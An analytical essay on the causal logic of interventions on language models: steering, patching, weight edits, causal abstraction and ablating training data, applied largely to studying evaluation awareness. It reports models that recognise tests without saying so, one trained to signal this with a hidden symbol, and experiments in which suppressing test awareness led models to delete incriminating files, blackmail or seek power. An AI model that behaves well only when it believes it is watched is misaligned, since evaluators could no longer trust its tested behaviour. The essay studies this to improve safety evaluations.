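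James Woodward's definition of an intervention helps to judge these methods. An intervention used to find X's effect on Y must change X and override whatever else normally determines X. It must affect Y only through X, and it must be statistically independent of Y's other causes. An evaluator can easily meet the last condition by making the same change on every prompt, but the others are harder to meet.

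Steering usually shifts a model's score on a direction without fixing it at a chosen value. If two prompts score 5 and 1 on a direction that represents testing, adding −3 leaves them at 2 and −2, so the score still depends on the prompt. A shift of a given size can have a definite effect, but it is not the effect of setting the variable to "real". Patching sets the chosen coordinates, which helps only if those coordinates represent the variable.

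Some edits fail to change the intended variable. Ravfogel and colleagues edited the weights of GPT2-XL, an older model, to move the Louvre from Paris to Rome. They took 75 sentences in which the original model had placed the museum in Paris, and generated what the edited model would have written with the same random draws. Only 54.6 percent of the new sentences placed the Louvre in Rome, and the rest still placed it in Paris.

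Other details also changed. In one sentence, the museum's founder changed from Bernard le Gendre to Pope Hadrian, and the founding date from 1308 to 1108. Ravfogel and colleagues cite such changes as evidence that the edit wasn't minimal. I'm not sure this change is evidence of that. If the Louvre were in Rome, a pope might well have founded it, and Woodward's definition allows any effect that goes through the location.

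The changes in their other experiment are harder to excuse. They had the original models continue the first five words of 500 Wikipedia sentences, which mostly had nothing to do with any of the edits, and again reused the random draws with the edited models. Editing a fact about the Louvre or koalas changed the continuations by 10 to 15 percent, measured by how many characters or words one would have to alter. Steering a model toward honesty or a different gender changed them more. These figures exaggerate the number of separate side effects, because one new word changes the context for every later word. But an edit with no side effects would have left most of the sentences unchanged.

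Steering can also have side effects on a model's capabilities. *SteeringControl* (2025), a benchmark for steering methods, measures how much steering one behavior changes others, which it calls entanglement. It finds that the amount depends on the model and the method. In Anthropic's *Persona vectors*, steering against an undesirable trait reversed it but made the model less intelligent. If a steered model gives a worse answer, the evaluator therefore has to determine whether the answer depends on the concept or steering has made the model less capable in general.

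### States the network would never reach

Woodward's definition doesn't require the changed system to be in a normal state. Adding that requirement is sensible for neural networks, because a network can respond to an abnormal state through parts that play no role in its ordinary behavior.

Changing a model's activations can easily produce abnormal states. Suppose that the normal activations for some category fill a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin. Taking the first coordinate from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle even though each coordinate is normal on its own. Grant and colleagues tested three popular methods, including patching and adding an average difference, and found that all three moved activations away from their natural distribution.

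They also built a tiny network to show why this can matter. It assigns an input to class A if the sum of three units is above zero, and to class B otherwise. Steering adds the average difference between A inputs and B inputs.

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
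| First B input, steered toward A | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B input, steered toward A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

As the researcher hoped, steering makes the network classify both B inputs as A. But for the first input, steering works through unit 3, which is inactive for every natural input. Someone who looked only at the outputs would wrongly take this result as confirmation of how the network tells A from B.

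An abnormal state can also be harmless. If later layers use only the sign of a number, it doesn't matter whether the number is 5 or 500. But a change that looks harmless in one context may alter the output in another, and nobody can test every context. Grant and colleagues trained the map to keep patched activations close to natural ones, which reduced the divergence in a Llama model without making the patching less accurate. They acknowledge that this lowers the risk of hidden routes but doesn't eliminate it.

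### If the model took the test for real

In 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 100 invented scenarios that gave it an opportunity to misbehave, such as by deleting evidence of its own misconduct. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reports that the model took none of these opportunities, but that in more than 80 percent of the scenarios it mentioned that it might be in a test. Would it have behaved as well if it had believed the situation was real? Here, "believed" can simply refer to whatever internal state the model is in when it handles an ordinary request.

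A model's unprompted remarks about being tested are poor evidence of whether it recognizes a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute on two later Claude models. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5 percent of the time and Opus 4.6 identified them 45.5 percent of the time. Yet Opus 4.5 raised the subject unprompted in 11.0 percent of interactions, and Opus 4.6 in only 2.3 percent. Anyone who counted only unprompted remarks would have concluded that the newer model noticed fewer tests.

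One way to answer the question is to remove cues from the prompt that suggest a test. UK AISI built a tool that simulates realistic deployment for this purpose. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that the plausibility of the task matters more than the realism of the scenario, and that deleting instructions about the model's own thinking from the system prompt eliminated the model's awareness of being evaluated. Editing the prompt keeps the network in states it could normally reach, but the edit is a compound treatment. A model that behaves worse without those instructions may have stopped suspecting a test, or it may have needed them to think carefully.

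Another way is to tell the model that the situation is real. Donnelly and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognized an evaluation, and to avoid mentioning evaluations in words. They then compared the effect of statements in the prompt with the effect of steering. The table gives the percentage of answers that contained the sign.

| Prompts | No statement | "Not an evaluation" | "Deployment" | Steered toward deployment |
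|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions | 99.7 | 0.1 | 98.3 | 90.6 |
| BBH, reasoning puzzles | 63.2 | 0.9 | 61.0 | 37.9 |
| EvalAwareBench, a test of evaluation awareness | 11.7 | 0.3 | 6.4 | 0.2 |
| WildChat, real users' requests | 14.8 | 0.2 | 7.6 | 0.9 |

The middle columns show that "this is not an evaluation" and "this is deployment" are different treatments. On exam questions, the first removed the sign almost entirely and the second had almost no effect. Donnelly and colleagues suggest that the model can accept that it has been deployed and still think someone is evaluating it. "If the model believed the situation was real" is therefore ambiguous unless the evaluator specifies which belief she means.

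It is also uncertain whether the first statement changed a belief. The model had learned from about 164,000 invented documents that models like it use the sign when they think they are being evaluated. A prompt that says the model is not being evaluated might stop it from applying that rule without changing how it regards the questions. The sign also hardly ever appeared in the two sets of tasks where the model uses tools, even when the prompt said they were evaluations. Those tasks most resemble the scenarios that worry safety researchers.

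### Steering away from the idea of a test

Anthropic's researchers identified directions in Sonnet 4.5's activations related to tests or fakery, some from pairs of prompts and some with a tool that breaks activations into recurring patterns called *features*. They then suppressed these directions one at a time. Suppressing any of them made the model mention tests less, and suppressing some also led it to misbehave. For most directions it misbehaved in 0 to 5 of the 100 scenarios, and the maximum was 8 or 9. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11 without any steering.

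As an important control, Anthropic also steered along ten random features at the same strength. None caused any misbehavior, so a hard push alone is not enough to make the model misbehave. The control is less informative about the directions that came from pairs of prompts, because Anthropic did not match their strength to that of the features. The researchers also chose strengths by trial and error to get the largest visible effect without garbled output, which is reasonable for testing whether an effect exists but not for estimating its size.

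The result varied with the scenario. On 50 prompts that tested whether the model would sabotage research, Sonnet 4.5 always mentioned a test, and suppression raised misbehavior from zero to a few percent. On prompts about financial crimes, misbehavior stayed at zero throughout. An earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive, and under some directions it behaved worse than Sonnet 4.

Anthropic raises two doubts about its own experiment. First, a direction might combine awareness of tests with something ethical, so suppressing the direction would weaken both. The researchers think this is unlikely because their prompts didn't mention good or bad behavior. Second, in one scenario the steered model deleted incriminating files without any of the reasoning that usually precedes such an act. The steering may have made the model treat the scenario as real, or it may just have impaired the model's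 thinking.

Later work adds to the first doubt. According to Smith's AI-generated news summary, *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, researchers at the institute repeated the method on the open model GLM-5, using a scenario in which the model can resort to blackmail. For comparison, they made vectors from unrelated sentences, such as a pair about putting a book on the top or bottom shelf. The book vector changed the rate of blackmail about as much as a vector for evaluation did. Steering the model toward the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail, while steering it toward the top shelf led it to say that it was in a test and to behave well.

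If the summary is accurate, random features are too lenient a control for vectors made from sentences. An evaluator should compare a vector that represents testing with many vectors made in the same way from irrelevant sentences, just as she would compare a name swap with paraphrases of matching size. The institute's team thinks Anthropic's experiments probably revealed a real effect of awareness. I agree that this is more likely, because the ten random features produced no misbehavior. But the GLM-5 result makes it hard to tell how much of the 8 or 9 percent is due to awareness.

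Even a well-chosen pair of prompts can combine several contrasts. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* describes a vector that represents grading by a machine rather than a person. In a comment on the post, a reader split the vector into a part for who does the grading and a part for the criterion. The model's power-seeking score was 19 without steering, 33 with the whole vector, 42 with the first part alone, 13 with the second part alone, and 24 with a random vector. The experiment was quick, but the two parts moved the score in opposite directions, so "the effect of believing that a machine is grading" depended on which part was meant.

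There is also no reliable way to tell whether steering changed the belief. Heidari and colleagues found that internal directions could separate test prompts from real requests in all six open models they studied. But for individual prompts, the correlation between the strength of this signal and how much the models' answers revealed awareness of a test was below 0.19. Pushing activations toward the test side made three of the four models they steered mention tests more, and the fourth returned empty answers at some strengths. Donnelly and colleagues tried to predict the section sign from activations, using three families of methods. The best method in each family had a median score between 0.63 and 0.72, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

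*Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that steering toward unawareness of being tested doubled the rate at which Qwen3 carried out harmful tasks, but that the effect varied between models. A result for one model is therefore little help in predicting the result for another.

Steering a model that has read an obviously artificial scenario has a deeper problem. The prompt still contains every sign of a test, while the steered activations represent the situation as real. The model may never be in that combination of states during ordinary use, just as a society may contain no wealthy members of an excluded group. Removing the cues from the prompt avoids this mismatch but changes the scenario. I think an evaluator should try both methods separately. If the model misbehaves in both cases, but irrelevant edits and irrelevant steering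 vectors don't have this effect, then recognition of the test is a good explanation for its earlier restraint. If only steering has an effect, damage to the network remains a serious alternative explanation.

### Claiming that a network contains a variable

These interventions assume that the network has a variable for gender or for being tested. Researchers defend that assumption with *causal abstraction*, the framework behind the two-level model of race. Here the upper level is a simple algorithm, the lower level is the network, and patching tests whether the two match.

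A researcher might think that one layer of a network that computes a × b + c contains the product a × b. To test this, she can run the network on 2 × 3 + 4, where the product is 6, and on 5 × 4 + 1, where it is 20. She then copies what she takes to be the product from the second run into the first. If she is right, the first run should now output 20 + 4 = 24. The network's *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such tests in which it gives the predicted answer.

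The same test could provide evidence that different cues to an applicant's gender produce the same internal state, which edits to a prompt could not. An evaluator would copy the supposed gender coordinates from a run with "she" in a reference letter into a run with a man's first name, then check whether the score moves to what it would be for a woman's first name. If this works for every pair of cues, the model has something that plays the role of gender in that decision.

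The objection is that a researcher who may use any map she likes can find almost any variable. Grant and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Sutter and others, which argues that under certain assumptions a sufficiently powerful nonlinear map can align any algorithm with a neural network. The arithmetic example shows how. Suppose the layer actually stores only a and b, and the network multiplies them later. The researcher uses a map that turns (a, b) into (a × b, b):

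1. In the first run, the layer contains (2, 3), which the map turns into (6, 3).
2. She replaces 6 with 20, the product from the second run, and gets (20, 3).
3. The inverse map turns this into (20/3, 3).
4. The network multiplies the two numbers and adds 4, which gives 24.

The test succeeds whenever b isn't zero, even though the map did the multiplication and the layer never computed a product. Testing on new numbers wouldn't expose the mistake, because the map works for those too.

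One remedy is to allow only linear maps, as Grant and colleagues do. That rules out this trick, but it would also hide any real variable that the network stores nonlinearly. Checking for abnormal states helps too. If the network has only ever received whole numbers, 20/3 is a warning sign, though a product of 12 would have given 4, which looks normal. A researcher can also run the same search on an untrained network. If she finds the variable there too, her result comes from the map rather than the model.

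Unless the evaluator limits the map in some way, "the model represents gender" is too easy to confirm to be very informative. A limit makes it a testable claim about a particular kind of representation, and the evaluator should report that limit along with the accuracy.

### Training without some of the data

An evaluator may also want to know where a model's behavior came from. Suppose she suspects that certain training feedback made the model favor some names over others. The intervention is easy to define, since a developer can train a second copy without that feedback and compare the two. The developer doesn't have to locate a representation, and the second copy is in a normal state for a model trained that way.

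The description still needs detail, because the developer can either train on less data or replace the feedback with other data, and the two may give different models. If other examples taught the same preference, removing the feedback might change nothing, even though the feedback alone would have been enough to teach it, as with the two rocks and the bottle.

The result also depends on chance, because training starts from random weights and processes the data in a random order. Two models trained on identical data can therefore have different gaps. Reusing the random seed doesn't fully solve this, since removing examples can change which of the remaining ones end up in the same batch. The sensible measure is the average gap over many training runs.

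In an invented example, the gap averages 2.0 percentage points across five runs with the feedback and 1.5 points across five runs without it, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points within each group. The 0.5-point difference has a standard error of about 0.5 points, so the feedback may have had no effect. Halving the standard error would take about 20 runs of each kind. That is affordable for a small model, but developers usually can't afford even a second run of a leading model.

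Researchers therefore use cheaper estimates. The best known, the *influence function*, predicts how a model's weights θ would change if one of its n training examples, z, were absent:

θ without z ≈ θ + (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the direction of the weight change that increases the model's error on z fastest, and H describes how sharply the average error curves around the current weights. The formula requires only the finished model, but its derivation assumes that training ended at the one set of weights with the lowest error, and that removing the example changes those weights only slightly.

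Large networks can reach low error with many different sets of weights, and developers normally stop training before the error reaches a minimum. For such a network, the formula is closer to describing how the existing model would change if the example counted slightly less and training continued from there. A model trained from scratch without the example could end up with very different weights. Training the finished model to forget the feedback, in the spirit of *CausaLM*, likewise shows what this model does after additional training. Either method may help a developer weaken the preference in a model already in use, but neither establishes that the model would have lacked the preference if it had never received the feedback.
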